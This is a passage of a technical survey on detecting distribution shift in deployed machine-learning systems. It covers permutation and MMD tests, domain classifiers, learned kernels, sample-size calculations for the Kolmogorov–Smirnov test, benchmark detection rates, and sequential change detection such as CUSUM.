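| {0, 4} and {1, 3} | 0.0000001 and 0.018 | 0.184 | −0.35 |

The real division has the largest statistic by far, but it is one of only three, so the p-value is 1/3. With two points on each side, no result could be significant, even if the batch were at 3,000 and 4,000. Three points on each side allow 10 distinct divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. Four on each side allow 35, which lowers it to 0.029, so equal samples need at least four points each to reach the 5% level. Fewer new points are needed if the reference sample is larger. Two new points and five reference points allow 21 divisions,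 for a smallest possible p-value of 0.048.

Real samples can be divided in far too many ways to check them all, so the computer draws some divisions at random. With 200 random shuffles, the p-value is one plus the number of shuffles that match or exceed the real statistic, divided by 201. The extra one counts the real division. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that omits it, which can produce a p-value of exactly zero and slightly too many false alarms. Shuffling fails if neighbouring data points depend on one another, as they often do in an agent's episodes, because the points are then no longer exchangeable.

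With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian one in the example, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The test can therefore in principle detect any difference in the representation, including a change in dependence that the KS tests miss, but in practice it can easily miss differences much finer or broader than the kernel's width. With exp(−100(x − y)²) in place of the kernel above, every similarity in the example would be practically zero, and so would the statistic for all three divisions. A common choice of width is the median distance between the pooled points. Newer tests such as MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE combine several widths, so one badly chosen width matters less.

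The reference sample can be larger than the batch. In the experiments of *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025), using all the available points gave more power than trimming the larger sample. But the number of similarities to compute grows with the square of the number of points. For example, a reference sample of 10,000 and a batch of 200 form 52 million pairs. Because of this growth, Rabanser and colleagues stopped running their kernel tests at 1,000 target samples.

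Random Fourier features make the amount of computation proportional to the number of points. They replace each point with the values of a few hundred randomly chosen waves at that point. The dot product of two points' values approximates the kernel, so MMD² is roughly the squared distance between the two samples' average values. On the Trendyol table, Pullu and colleagues used this method to process a batch of 2.75 million rows in about 2.7 seconds on a computing cluster. The exact statistic with 200 shuffles took 36 seconds on samples of only 3,000 rows.

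Their results also show that the source of the threshold matters a great deal. The exact test, with its threshold set by shuffling, raised an alarm on 98% of the batches with no added shift. The approximate test did so on 3%, and detected 80% of the stronger shifts. The difference probably comes from the thresholds rather than the approximation. The team set the approximate test's threshold using 29 earlier batches without an added shift, so it accounted for the ordinary variation between batches. Shuffling does not account for this variation, because it treats any difference in distribution as a shift, and batches of live data rarely come from exactly the same distribution.

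A threshold from past batches has weaknesses too. Twenty-nine batches are few for estimating a rare event, and one outlier, about 20 times the average, largely determined the threshold. Some of the batches used to set it also counted towards the reported 3%. And if the earlier batches already contained a harmful shift, that shift would count as normal.

### Domain classifiers and the cost of splitting a batch

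A domain classifier is a model trained to tell source data from target data. If it can do so on unseen inputs, the distributions must differ. Rabanser and colleagues divide both samples in half, train the classifier on the first halves and measure its accuracy on the second. If there is no shift, and the held-out half contains equal numbers of source and target inputs, the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.5, which gives the p-value.

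The two samples have to contain the same number of inputs, or the developer has to change the baseline accuracy. With 900 reference inputs and 100 new ones, a classifier that labels every input "source" is right 90% of the time without having learned anything.

Splitting is necessary because a flexible classifier can memorise its training inputs and label nearly all of them correctly, even if both samples come from the same distribution. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) calls using the same data for training and testing "double dipping". The alternative, a permutation test that trains a new classifier after every shuffle, is usually too slow.

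Splitting a small batch leaves the classifier with less data for both training and testing. Suppose a developer has 100 new inputs and matches them with 100 reference inputs. Only 50 of the new inputs can be used for training, so the classifier learns less about the shift. The other 50, with 50 reference inputs, form a test set of 100, on which the classifier needs at least 59 correct answers for an alarm at the 5% level. If all 200 inputs could be used for testing, 113 correct answers, or 56.5%, would be enough. In the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues, the domain classifier did badly on batches of 100 or fewer but matched the other methods on larger ones.

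Several methods recover some of the loss. Cross-fitting tests each part of the data with a classifier trained on the rest, so every input contributes to the result. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* shows that this is valid if the training procedure is stable. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) repeats the split many times and combines the p-values, accounting for the fact that they come from the same data. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) keeps the split but makes better use of the test half by learning a function whose values should be higher when there is a shift. This allows a one-sided test, which has a lower threshold than a two-sided one.

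Domain classifiers can detect complicated differences in raw images that would be hard to specify in advance, and they help explain an alarm. Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between the training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that is supposed to be split at random. Many of the images the domain classifier identified most confidently were sixes. On average, the training sixes leaned slightly to the right, and the test sixes were more open. A KS test comparing the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Because the team picked out the sixes after looking at the data, this p-value is somewhat too small, but correcting for a choice among ten digits would not change the verdict.

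### Kernels learned from the data

Counting correct answers ignores how confident the domain classifier is. An input that it places far on the target side counts the same as one that it can barely classify. Liu and colleagues show that the accuracy test is almost a special case of MMD, with a very crude kernel that depends only on which side of the boundary each point lies. With that kernel, MMD equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 50%. This suggests learning a better kernel in place of a classifier. Theirs has the form

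κ(x, y) = [(1 − ε) g(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

Here φ is a neural network that extracts features, g is a Gaussian kernel on those features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The kernel scores two inputs as similar only if they are close to each other and have similar features. The ε keeps a small part of the score independent of the network, so the kernel can still distinguish any two distributions even if training goes wrong and the network gives every input the same features.

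Liu and colleagues train the kernel to maximise MMD² divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, which for large samples is close to maximising power. They don't maximise MMD² alone because multiplying a kernel by ten multiplies both MMD² and every shuffled value by ten, which leaves the p-value unchanged. As with a domain classifier, they train on one half of the data and test on the other, in this case with a permutation test.

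Learned kernels are most useful when the difference between the two distributions varies from one part of the data to another. In one of the paper's artificial examples, both distributions have nine clusters at the same positions, but each cluster in the target distribution is stretched in its own way. A test with a Gaussian kernel needs many samples to detect this difference because the kernel measures similarity the same way in every direction and every cluster, while the learned kernel adapts to each cluster.

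Liu and colleagues compared photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, training on 1,000 images from each and testing on another 1,031. Their test reported a difference in 74% of runs. A domain classifier did so in 45% of runs when they used its accuracy and 53% when they used its scores, and a Gaussian kernel with a learned width did so in only 32%. Both the kernel and the training goal contributed to the result. Across four other benchmarks, the learned kernel's average power was 76%, but it fell to 60% when they trained the same kind of kernel as an ordinary classifier.

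### Learning from the reference sample alone

A monitoring system usually has plenty of reference data but only a small batch to test, so splitting the batch is especially wasteful. *LOTTERY* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning only from the reference sample. It divides that sample into three parts and uses the first to build scores for new inputs. Some scores measure an input's distance from the reference average or from its nearest neighbours, and others measure its similarity to particular reference points. It then uses the second part to rescale the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

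For each score, the test averages the values in the batch and squares the result. It then adds up the squares, giving more weight to scores that vary little between samples of reference data but respond to small artificial disturbances. A permutation test compares the batch with the remaining part of the reference sample. Because the scores were fixed before the batch arrived, the test can use the whole batch and the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

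Tian and colleagues tried this on images altered to fool a classifier, with 100 reference images and only four new ones. Their test detected the alteration in 97% of trials. Ordinary MMD detected it in 52%, the learned kernel of Liu and colleagues in 21%, and a domain classifier in 7%, little more than its false-alarm rate. All the tests used the internal features of the classifier being fooled, where such alterations tend to stand out.

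The disadvantage is that the scores cannot adapt to the shift that has occurred. The method also needs enough reference data to learn from. On the artificial clusters, with 100 reference points and a batch of 50, it detected the difference in 8% of trials, compared with 12% for MMD-FUSE. With 1,000 reference points, it detected the difference in 73% of trials, while MMD-FUSE stayed at about 15%.

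### Windows of confidence scores

Bar-Shalom and colleagues replace the reference sample with a few stored numbers. Before deployment, they compute a classifier's confidence on source images and find ten confidence thresholds. The share of images above a threshold is its coverage. For each threshold, they calculate a lower bound on coverage that should hold for the source distribution with 99% probability. In deployment, the detector measures coverage in a window of recent images and averages the shortfalls below the ten bounds. If about 40% of source images exceed a threshold but only 22% of images in the window do, that threshold contributes a shortfall of about 18 percentage points. A t-test then determines whether the average shortfall is significantly above zero.

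The method did especially well on small windows. With 50 images per window, it ranked a shifted window above an unshifted one more than 90% of the time for all three networks tested. KS tests on softmax outputs were the strongest competitor and did better on some large windows. But the detector responds only to a fall in coverage, so it misses any shift that makes the classifier more confident, including shifts that make it confident in wrong predictions.

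The t-test's significance level needs checking on unshifted data. The bounds are almost equal to the expected coverage, so the coverage of a small window will often fall below them by chance. The test also counts each image ten times, once per threshold, as if these were independent observations. The main results measure how well the test ranks windows, which does not show whether a 5% level produces 5% false alarms.

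### Computing costs and advance settings

Every choice in a test has to be made without looking at the batch, or by using a part of it that the test does not reuse. A developer who tries five kernels on a suspicious batch and reports the smallest p-value has run five tests. The reference sample also needs to stay fixed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares recent scores with a frozen reference, because a reference that keeps updating can gradually fill with shifted data, which makes the shift harder to detect. This requires an initial period to collect the reference.

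| Test | Computation for each batch | What to fix beforehand, besides the reference data, representation and significance level |
|---|---|---|
| KS on each dimension | Sorting: about d(m log m + k log k) steps | Correction for multiple tests |
| Chi-squared | Counting k predictions | Which rare classes to merge |
| MMD with shuffling | About d(m + k)² steps, then (m + k)² per shuffle | Kernel, rule for its width, number of shuffles |
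| Domain classifier | Training a model, then one pass over the test half | Model, training procedure, split, balance of the samples |
| Learned kernel | Training a model, then MMD on the test half | Network, training procedure, split, number of shuffles |
| Confidence window | About k steps | The ten thresholds and their bounds |

Bar-Shalom and colleagues ran a simulation with a million reference points and a window of ten images. Their detector took 0.0005 seconds, while KS tests on softmax outputs took 95 seconds. Much of this gap is avoidable, because the KS tests reprocessed the whole reference sample for each window. A program that sorts the reference values once and stores them would need only a quick search for each new value.

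### The same test in different software

Almansour and Tonguz compared two open-source libraries, Alibi Detect and NannyML, on aerial photographs. They ran four tests from each, and KS was the only one that both libraries offered. Both versions of KS ran on a CPU, and Alibi Detect's was faster. Alibi Detect's MMD test ran on a GPU and was faster still, although it needs more computation in theory. These times exclude feature extraction and the wait for a window to fill, which is about a minute for 64 photographs at one per second.

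The choice of statistic also affected detection. Alibi Detect's Cramér–von Mises test was the one that already did well with 16 photographs. It sums the squared gaps between F_p and F_q, whereas KS uses only the largest gap. NannyML's Hellinger distance test, which compares the two samples' histograms, detected few shifts with 16 photographs.

Alibi Detect and NannyML implement the KS test differently. Alibi Detect uses the KS function from the scientific library SciPy and by default applies a 0.05 level with the Bonferroni correction, according to source code published by Seldon. NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods* describes a test that uses the distance D itself. By default, it keeps the original reference values only if there are fewer than 10,000 rows. Otherwise, it groups them into bins and compares the bins' frequencies, which saves memory but can hide a difference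 within a single bin. Users can also set their own threshold rule for each method, according to NannyML's *Univariate Drift Detection*. The same data could therefore raise an alarm in one library and not in the other. Almansour and Tonguz did not test which of these differences caused the gap in speed.

Independent implementations of the same test can also give similar results. Pullu and colleagues wrote their own code for three of the tests in *Failing Loudly* and repeated the original experiments. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. The largest differences, about 14 points, were for KS tests on random projections, and the team could not fully explain one of them.

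## How many samples it takes to see a shift

The number of samples a test needs depends mainly on how far the shift moves the distribution of the representation. Twenty images can be enough to detect that a camera has failed, while 20,000 admissions may not be enough to detect that one patient in a hundred now comes from a new clinic. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, we can calculate the required number of samples by hand, and the result explains much of what experiments have found.

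### Why half the shift needs four times the batch

Suppose that a fraction a of the target data comes from some new distribution r, and the rest still comes from the source distribution p. Let F now stand for shares in the distributions themselves, not in the samples. In each dimension of the representation, the share of target data at or below a value z is

F_q(z) = (1 − a) F_p(z) + a F_r(z),

so the gap between target and source is

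F_q(z) − F_p(z) = a (F_r(z) − F_p(z)).

F_r and F_p both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap is at most a. If 10% of a hospital's X-rays come from a new scanner, no cumulative distribution moves by more than 0.1, however different the new images look. The gap is usually smaller, since it reaches 0.1 only if all the new images score below all the old ones, or all score above them.

The test raises an alarm when the observed gap D reaches a threshold. If nothing has changed, the chance that D √(mk/(m + k)) reaches a value M is at most about 2 exp(−2M²), where m is the size of the reference sample and k the size of the batch. Setting this equal to α/d, the level that the Bonferroni correction allows each of d dimensions, gives

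threshold = c √(1/m + 1/k), with c = √(ln(2d/α) / 2).

The bound is very accurate for large samples. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, report that where the bound equals 0.05, the limiting probability is 0.04999922. They proved the bound for two samples of equal size with at least 458 points each. They also checked it by computer for samples of unequal size, up to 200 points, and found only three exceptions, all with at most three points in each sample. When both samples had between 100 and 200 points and differed in size, the bound was at least 1.05 times the true probability, so a test that uses it is slightly conservative.

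With ten dimensions and an overall level of 5%, c is 1.73. With 10,000 reference points, the threshold is then about 0.55 for a batch of 10, 0.17 for a batch of 100 and 0.057 for a batch of 1,000. When the reference sample is much larger than the batch, the threshold is close to c/√k, where k is the batch size, so a gap of size a reaches it when k is about c²/a², or 3/a². Halving the gap therefore quadruples the batch size required. With 10,000 reference points, a gap of 0.1 reaches the threshold at about 309 samples.

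A batch of 309 samples, which puts the threshold at 0.1, gives roughly even odds of detecting a true gap of 0.1. The observed gap at the same value of z varies around 0.1 from batch to batch, with a standard deviation of up to 0.029. The odds may be slightly better than even because the test uses the largest gap it finds at any z. Detecting the shift nine times out of ten requires a threshold well below 0.1, which takes about 600 samples. The table gives both batch sizes for several gaps, again with ten dimensions and 10,000 reference points.

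| True gap | Batch for roughly even odds | Batch for about 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 76 | 143 |
| 0.1 | 309 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 1,360 | 2,900 |
| 0.02 | 29,800 | impossible |
| 0.01 | impossible | impossible |

These figures assume independent samples, and successive steps of an agent's episode provide less evidence than the same number of independent inputs.

The number of samples this test needs grows slowly with the number of dimensions, d, because d appears only inside a logarithm. A gap of 0.1 in one dimension reaches the threshold at 309 samples when there are ten dimensions, and at about 560 when there are 1,000.

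The 1/a² rule also has exceptions. Suppose zeros make up a tenth of a collection of handwritten digits and then disappear, and a classifier recognises every digit correctly. The gap is 0.1, so the KS test needs about 309 images. But the chance that 51 images from the source contain no zeros is below 0.5%, so a test that counted each digit, at the same corrected level, could detect the shift with 51. When something common vanishes, or something previously impossible appears, the necessary batch can grow in proportion to 1/a instead of 1/a². The KS test needs more images because it applies the same threshold everywhere, although chance gaps are smaller near the ends of a distribution.

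### How the reference sample limits detection

The last row of the table shows that no batch is large enough to detect a gap of 0.01. As the batch grows, the threshold falls towards a limit of c/√m, which is 0.017 for 10,000 reference points. The reference sample only estimates the source distribution, and its chance errors could produce a gap of 0.01. To have a 50% chance of detecting such a gap, a developer would need about 30,000 reference points and an unlimited batch, or about 60,000 points in each sample.

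For a gap of 0.1, the size of the reference sample matters only if it is small. An unlimited reference sample would reduce the necessary batch from 309 points to 300. The batch needs about 430 points with a reference sample of 1,000, about 750 with 500, and about 210,000 with 300. A reference sample ten times as large as the batch raises the threshold by about 5% compared with an unlimited one, so there is little reason to store much more than that.

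Reference data also have to be drawn the same way as the batch. In the product-ranking table from Trendyol, identifier columns made the KS test raise an alarm on every batch. Pullu and colleagues had compared the first 10,000 rows of a reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each batch. Two identifier columns showed a gap of about 0.20 whether or not the team had added a shift, while the added shift produced a gap of about 0.06 in the column it changed. By the formula above, the threshold for samples of this size was about 0.02, so the samples were large enough to detect the added shift. The team has not yet established how much of the problem came from the identifiers and how much from taking the first rows instead of random ones. In either case, a larger reference sample drawn the same way would not have helped.

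### Detection rates in *Failing Loudly*

The formula shows when the KS test can detect a gap of a given size, but not how large a gap a particular shift will produce. Rabanser and colleagues measured detection rates directly, and their experiments became the standard comparison for later work. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, and compared images from an unaltered validation set with images from an altered test set. The batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, and the overall significance level was 5%.

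In some runs, the team added random noise to the test images, and in others they rotated, shifted and enlarged the images, using three strengths for both types of change. In other runs, they made small changes designed to fool the classifier, or removed images of one class (a "knock-out"). Two more types of shift combined a medium image change with either a knock-out or a batch containing only one class. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images it applied to, and the team repeated each setting on five random splits of the data.

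The table shows the percentage of runs in which a test detected the shift. BBSD here means KS tests on the classifier's softmax outputs.

| Test and shifts | 10 images | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSD, all shifts | 19 | 28 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| MMD on an untrained autoencoder, all shifts | 20 | 27 | 43 | 61 | not run |
| Domain classifier, all shifts | 1 | 3 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
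| BBSD, large shifts | 32 | 54 | 82 | 96 | 100 |
| BBSD, medium shifts | 14 | 21 | 38 | 66 | 76 |
| BBSD, small shifts | 0 | 0 | 14 | 40 | 54 |
| BBSD, 100% altered | 26 | 41 | 64 | 84 | 86 |
| BBSD, 50% altered | 14 | 28 | 53 | 72 | 85 |
| BBSD, 10% altered | 11 | 15 | 25 | 54 | 66 |

BBSD detected more than half of the large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect more than half of the small ones. Batches made up of a single class considerably raised the overall rate for large shifts. With 20 images, the test detected these every time, and the other three kinds of large shift between 27% and 50% of the time.

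The figure of 25% for batches of 100 with 10% of images altered also overstates how well the test detects small shifts. It includes two of the ten types of shift that change much more than a tenth of the batch. One always applies the medium image change to half of the images, and the other always consists of a single class. Averaged over all three percentages, BBSD detected these two in 93% and 100% of runs at 100 images. If the ten types carry equal weight, these two account for most of the 25%, and the detection rate for the other eight was below 10%, not much above the false-alarm rate. The formula predicts this, because altering 10% of the images cannot produce a gap above 0.1, and the threshold at 100 images is 0.17. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit such cases better.

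The knock-outs allow a closer check of the formula. Removing a whole class takes away about a tenth of the data, so the largest possible gap is about 0.1. Removing half of the class limits the gap to about 0.047, and removing a tenth of it to about 0.009. With ten softmax outputs and 10,000 reference images, the formula predicts an even chance of detection at about 300 images in the first case and 1,500 in the second, while no batch is large enough in the third. About a third of the knock-out runs should therefore raise an alarm at 500 images, and about two thirds at 10,000. The measured rates were 7% at 200 images, 33% at 500, 40% at 1,000 and 70% at 10,000. This match is closer than expected from such a rough calculation, since real classifiers confuse some classes and a few runs raise false alarms.

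The formula does not explain every failure. BBSD detected the weakest noise in only 10% of runs, even with 10,000 images. This noise barely changes the classifier's outputs, so the gap is tiny even though every image may have changed.

### How far these rates can be trusted

Each rate for a single type of shift is calculated from 30 runs, one for each combination of two image collections, three percentages and five splits. With 30 runs, a true rate of 50% could easily be measured as anything from 32% to 68%. The splits also reuse the same images, so the runs are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

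The images are small (28 by 28 pixels in greyscale for MNIST, 32 by 32 in colour for CIFAR-10), and the main experiments use artificial shifts. The overall averages depend on the mix of shifts tested. Adding two more levels of very weak noise would have lowered BBSD's 79% without any change to the test, so that figure is not the chance of catching a shift in a hospital or a warehouse. The comparison between methods is more robust because all of them were tested on the same shifts, but a different mix could still change their ranking.

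The partial reproduction by Pullu and colleagues covered KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and MMD on raw pixels. Two of their detection rates, for MMD at 1,000 images and KS on raw pixels at 10,000, were within 0.7 percentage points of the original. They did not rerun BBSD or the domain classifier, so their work supports the general pattern but does not directly test the best-performing method.

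In the reproduction, detection rates also differed widely between the two image collections. At 1,000 images, all three tests detected every combined shift on MNIST but only about 60% of those on CIFAR-10. MMD detected 60% of the knock-outs on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, MMD detected 7% of the shifts that used images altered to fool the classifier, and the KS tests detected none. An average over both collections therefore describes neither well. Tests on raw pixels may do even worse on larger and more varied photographs.

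Their results for random noise test the 1/a² rule. When all the images were noisy, the median p-value of the KS test on raw pixels fell below 0.05 at 50 images. When half were noisy, it did so at 200, four times as many, as the rule predicts. When a tenth were noisy, the rule predicts 5,000. The median fell below 0.05 at 10,000 images but not at 1,000, and the team tested no sizes in between.

### When a larger batch does not help

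Changing the representation can improve a test's results on the same benchmark. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Stimper and colleagues, 2022) repeated the benchmark with a test that learns its own score. An automated system spends up to five minutes fitting a model on half of the reference images and half of the new ones, so that reference images get high scores and new images get low ones. The test then compares the average scores of the remaining reference and new images, and gets its p-value by shuffling the scores between the two groups. The reference and new samples were always the same size.

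This test detected 46% of shifts with 100 images, 67% with 1,000 and 87% with 10,000. With 100 or 1,000 images, it did about as well as BBSD, which has the advantage of a classifier already trained on tens of thousands of images. With 10,000, its detection rate was eight percentage points higher than BBSD's.

Part of that lead comes from the weakest noise. At 10,000 images, Kübler and colleagues' learning system detected this noise in 3% of runs when given only softmax outputs and in 80% when given raw pixels. Overall, though, softmax outputs did slightly better than raw pixels in small batches. Kübler and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. They say a compact representation lets a test learn from little data, but the test then misses some shifts no matter how much data it gets.

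They also tried a version that counts correct answers, as an ordinary domain classifier does. It detected 43% of shifts at 100 images, compared with 21% for the domain classifier of Rabanser and colleagues. That classifier's weakness in small batches therefore seems to come mostly from the fixed network that Rabanser and colleagues trained, and less from splitting the data and counting correct answers. Using the continuous scores instead of counts raised the rate to 46%.

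*MAGDiff* (2023) reports a similar contrast between a classifier's vector of output probabilities and a representation based on its internal activations. With strong noise on MNIST, KS tests on either representation detected the shift every time at about 1,000 images. With weak noise, the test on output probabilities failed even at the largest sample size, while the test on the activation-based representation had some power at 100 images and very high power in large samples.

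A developer can diagnose a weak detector before deployment by simulating a shift and measuring the detection rate at several batch sizes. If the rate keeps rising with batch size, more data will help. If it stays near the false-alarm rate as the batch grows from 100 to 10,000 images, the representation probably doesn't preserve the shift, and waiting for a larger batch will only delay the response.

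### Sample sizes on natural data

Results on medical images are a better guide to what to expect in practice than results on a benchmark of tiny pictures. Roschewitz and colleagues varied the mix of scanners in a collection of mammograms from six machines and repeated each draw 200 times, compared with the five splits used in *Failing Loudly*. With 250 new exams and 1,000 reference exams, a test on classifier outputs detected 25% of the scanner shifts, while tests on features from trained encoders detected at least 80%. For changes in how common a condition was, classifier outputs did much better than features. The batch size needed with a given representation therefore depends on the kind of shift.

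Each exam in that study has four images of the same patient, so 250 exams contain 1,000 images. The team sampled and shuffled whole exams, because treating the four images as independent would cause too many false alarms. In the formula, the batch size is closer to 250 than to 1,000.

Some natural shifts are so large that 16 images can suffice, as with the aerial photographs tested by Almansour and Tonguz. One of their networks, ResNet-18, turns each photograph into 512 features. By the formula, a KS test with the Bonferroni correction would need some feature to shift by more than about half of its distribution to raise an alarm at that batch size. A move from one collection of photographs to another can do this, since location, camera and processing all change together. The authors acknowledge that their design cannot separate these causes. They also found that the same method could behave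 differently with another network or another target collection, so a batch size that works in one deployment needs checking in the next. (Detectron, a test that looks only for harmful shifts, is also meant for small batches.)

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) compares how uncertain a language model is about each token in two classes of generated text. Across 80 combinations of model and dataset, the median KS gap was 0.100. With one dimension, a 5% level and two samples of equal size, the formula gives a 50% chance of detecting a gap of this size at about 370 tokens from each class. The experiments used eight sample sizes from 50 to 10,000 tokens. Five of these are above 370, so the test should detect the gap in a typical combination at five of the eight sizes, or 62.5% of the time. Of the 3,200 tests, 65% were significant. Some combinations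 had gaps so small that tests on 10,000 tokens did not always detect them.

At the largest scale, random variation is no longer the main obstacle to detecting a shift. Pullu and colleagues added weak shifts to the Trendyol table, which changed the artificial label in 0.29% to 0.57% of all rows, and in up to about 1.4% of rows in the most affected batches. Their approximate MMD test detected none of these shifts, although each batch contained about 2.75 million rows. It detected most of the stronger shifts, which changed the label in about 26% of rows in the most affected batches. They tested nothing in between, so the smallest change the test can detect lies somewhere between about 1.4% and 26% of the rows in a batch.

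Sampling error is tiny in batches this large, but the threshold also reflected ordinary differences between the earlier batches used to set it. One outlier batch largely determined the threshold, and its product collections were 19% larger on average than those in the reference data. Adding rows lowers this kind of threshold only if longer batches average out the differences. The formula therefore gives a minimum batch size, and a developer should also measure how much ordinary past batches differ from the reference sample before choosing a size.

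## Testing a live stream again and again

A deployed monitor repeats its test whenever new data arrive, and each repeat is another chance of a false alarm. If a hospital runs twenty independent tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. After 100 tests, it is above 99%.

Testing one growing sample repeatedly also causes extra false alarms, even though the tests share data. A 5% guarantee holds for a sample size chosen in advance. If an analyst tests after every observation and stops at the first significant result, the sample size depends on the data, and the test is generally no longer valid, as *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) points out.

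The Bonferroni correction would give each of twenty tests a level of 0.25%. A permutation test with 200 shuffles could never raise an alarm at that level, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The correction also requires a known number of tests, but testing on a live system has no fixed end. A developer could instead start with a level of 2.5% and halve it for each further test, so that the levels never add up to more than 5%. But the tenth test would have a level of only 0.005%, so detecting a late change would require far more evidence than detecting an early one.

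### Choosing a window and a reference

Most monitors test a sliding window of recent data, and the window's length affects how soon they detect a change. With ten dimensions and 10,000 reference points, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has a threshold of about 0.17 for 100 new inputs and 0.057 for 1,000. If a sudden change creates a gap of 0.5, a window of 100 reaches its threshold when it contains about 35 changed inputs, while a window of 1,000 needs about 115 because the old inputs dilute the new ones. If the gap is only 0.1, the window of 100 will usually miss it even when every input in it has changed, but the window of 1,000 reaches its threshold after about 570 changed inputs.

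The best window length therefore depends on the size of the change, which nobody knows beforehand, as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note in *E-detectors*. Running several windows at once, as Kifer and colleagues did, covers more sizes of change but requires correcting for more tests.

The developer also has to choose what to compare the window with. In *Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts*, Marinova, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compare each batch only with the one before it, at the 5% significance level. Their server uses the result to decide when to send an updated model to a small device with a camera. They designed the system for abrupt changes, such as sudden fog in the images. Even an abrupt change can be detected in only one comparison, because by the next one both batches come from the new distribution.

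Comparing each batch with the one before it can miss a slow drift. Suppose a clinic tests 100 X-rays a week, and the gap between its current and original patients widens by 0.01 each week. Neighbouring batches differ by only 0.01, but the threshold for two samples of 100 is about 0.24, so the drift can continue undetected for years. Against a fixed reference sample of 10,000, the gap reaches the threshold of 0.17 in about 17 weeks. However, with a fixed reference, a permanent but harmless change will keep raising alarms until someone replaces the reference.

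### A long average run or a bounded chance of error

A developer can ask for one of two guarantees about false alarms. One is a long average run length, meaning the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes. The other is a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, explain why no monitor can have a finite average run length and also keep that chance below 100%. If the chance is below 100%, some unshifted streams never produce an alarm, so the average run length is infinite.

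CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, is the classic procedure for a long average run. It updates a score M after each observation x:

Mₙ = (q(xₙ) / p(xₙ)) × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1).

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x under the source and target distributions. The alarm sounds when the score M reaches a threshold c, which makes the average run length at least c. On the ageing ward, where the share of patients over 80 rises from 20% to 30%, each patient over 80 multiplies the score by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and each younger patient multiplies it by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Before the rise, the score tends to shrink, but the maximum in the formula stops these decreases from accumulating. After the rise, the score grows by nearly 3% per patient and reaches a threshold of 1,000 after roughly 245 patients.

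According to Shin and colleagues, if p and q are known, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any procedure with the same average run length. A developer can estimate p from reference data, but usually doesn't know q.

Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, need neither distribution. They compare a sliding window with a fixed reference and contribute a way to set the threshold. A common approach picks a threshold that the test statistic for the first full window exceeds with probability α, then keeps using it. But each later window shares all but one of its inputs with the window before it, so if the statistic was below the threshold for that window, it will probably stay below. False alarms become rarer than intended by an unknown amount, and real changes take longer to detect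 than necessary.

The method simulates the monitor on reference data. With a window of W inputs, it repeatedly sets aside a random stream of 2W − 1 inputs and slides the window along it, comparing the inputs at each position with the rest of the reference sample. The threshold for the first position is the value that a fraction α of the simulated streams exceed. The method discards those streams, sets the next threshold the same way from the remaining ones, and continues for W positions. After that the threshold can stay constant, because every input in the window has been through as many tests as its place in the window allows.

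On artificial data, this brought the average run length to within about 1% of its target, while two earlier detectors typically missed by 15% to 25%. Cobb and colleagues also ran a test on tissue scans, with 20,000 reference scans from three hospitals, a window of 100 scans and a target average of 5,000 scans between false alarms. The actual average was 4,949. When the scans came from a fourth hospital, the detector raised an alarm after 53 scans on average, when the new scans filled about half the window.

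The method also keeps the chance of a false alarm the same at every step. Setting only the average time to a false alarm does not ensure this, because a detector could reach the same average by often raising false alarms early and otherwise running for a very long time without one. Even with a constant rate, an average of 5,000 scans before a false alarm means an 18% chance of one within the first 1,000 scans.

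For a system that runs indefinitely, a long average time before a false alarm is usually a better guarantee than a limit on the chance of ever having one. Staff can investigate an occasional false alarm and restart the monitor, while limiting the chance of any false alarm makes late changes harder to detect. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, built detectors with each guarantee for streams whose distributions before and after the change are both unknown. When the chance of a false alarm is limited, their bound on the detection delay has an extra term that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

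If a detector's chance of ever raising a false alarm is bounded by α, its average delay is infinite. Suppose a stream changes from p to q after 1,000 observations. The detector must also raise no alarm, with probability at least 1 − α, on a stream that came from q all along. The two streams differ only in their first 1,000 observations, so if p and q can produce the same values, the detector has some chance of never detecting the change. It may still detect most changes quickly, but the rare infinite delays make the average infinite. Bounding the chance of a false alarm makes more sense for a trial with an end date, or when even one false alarm would have very serious consequences.

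### Testing by betting

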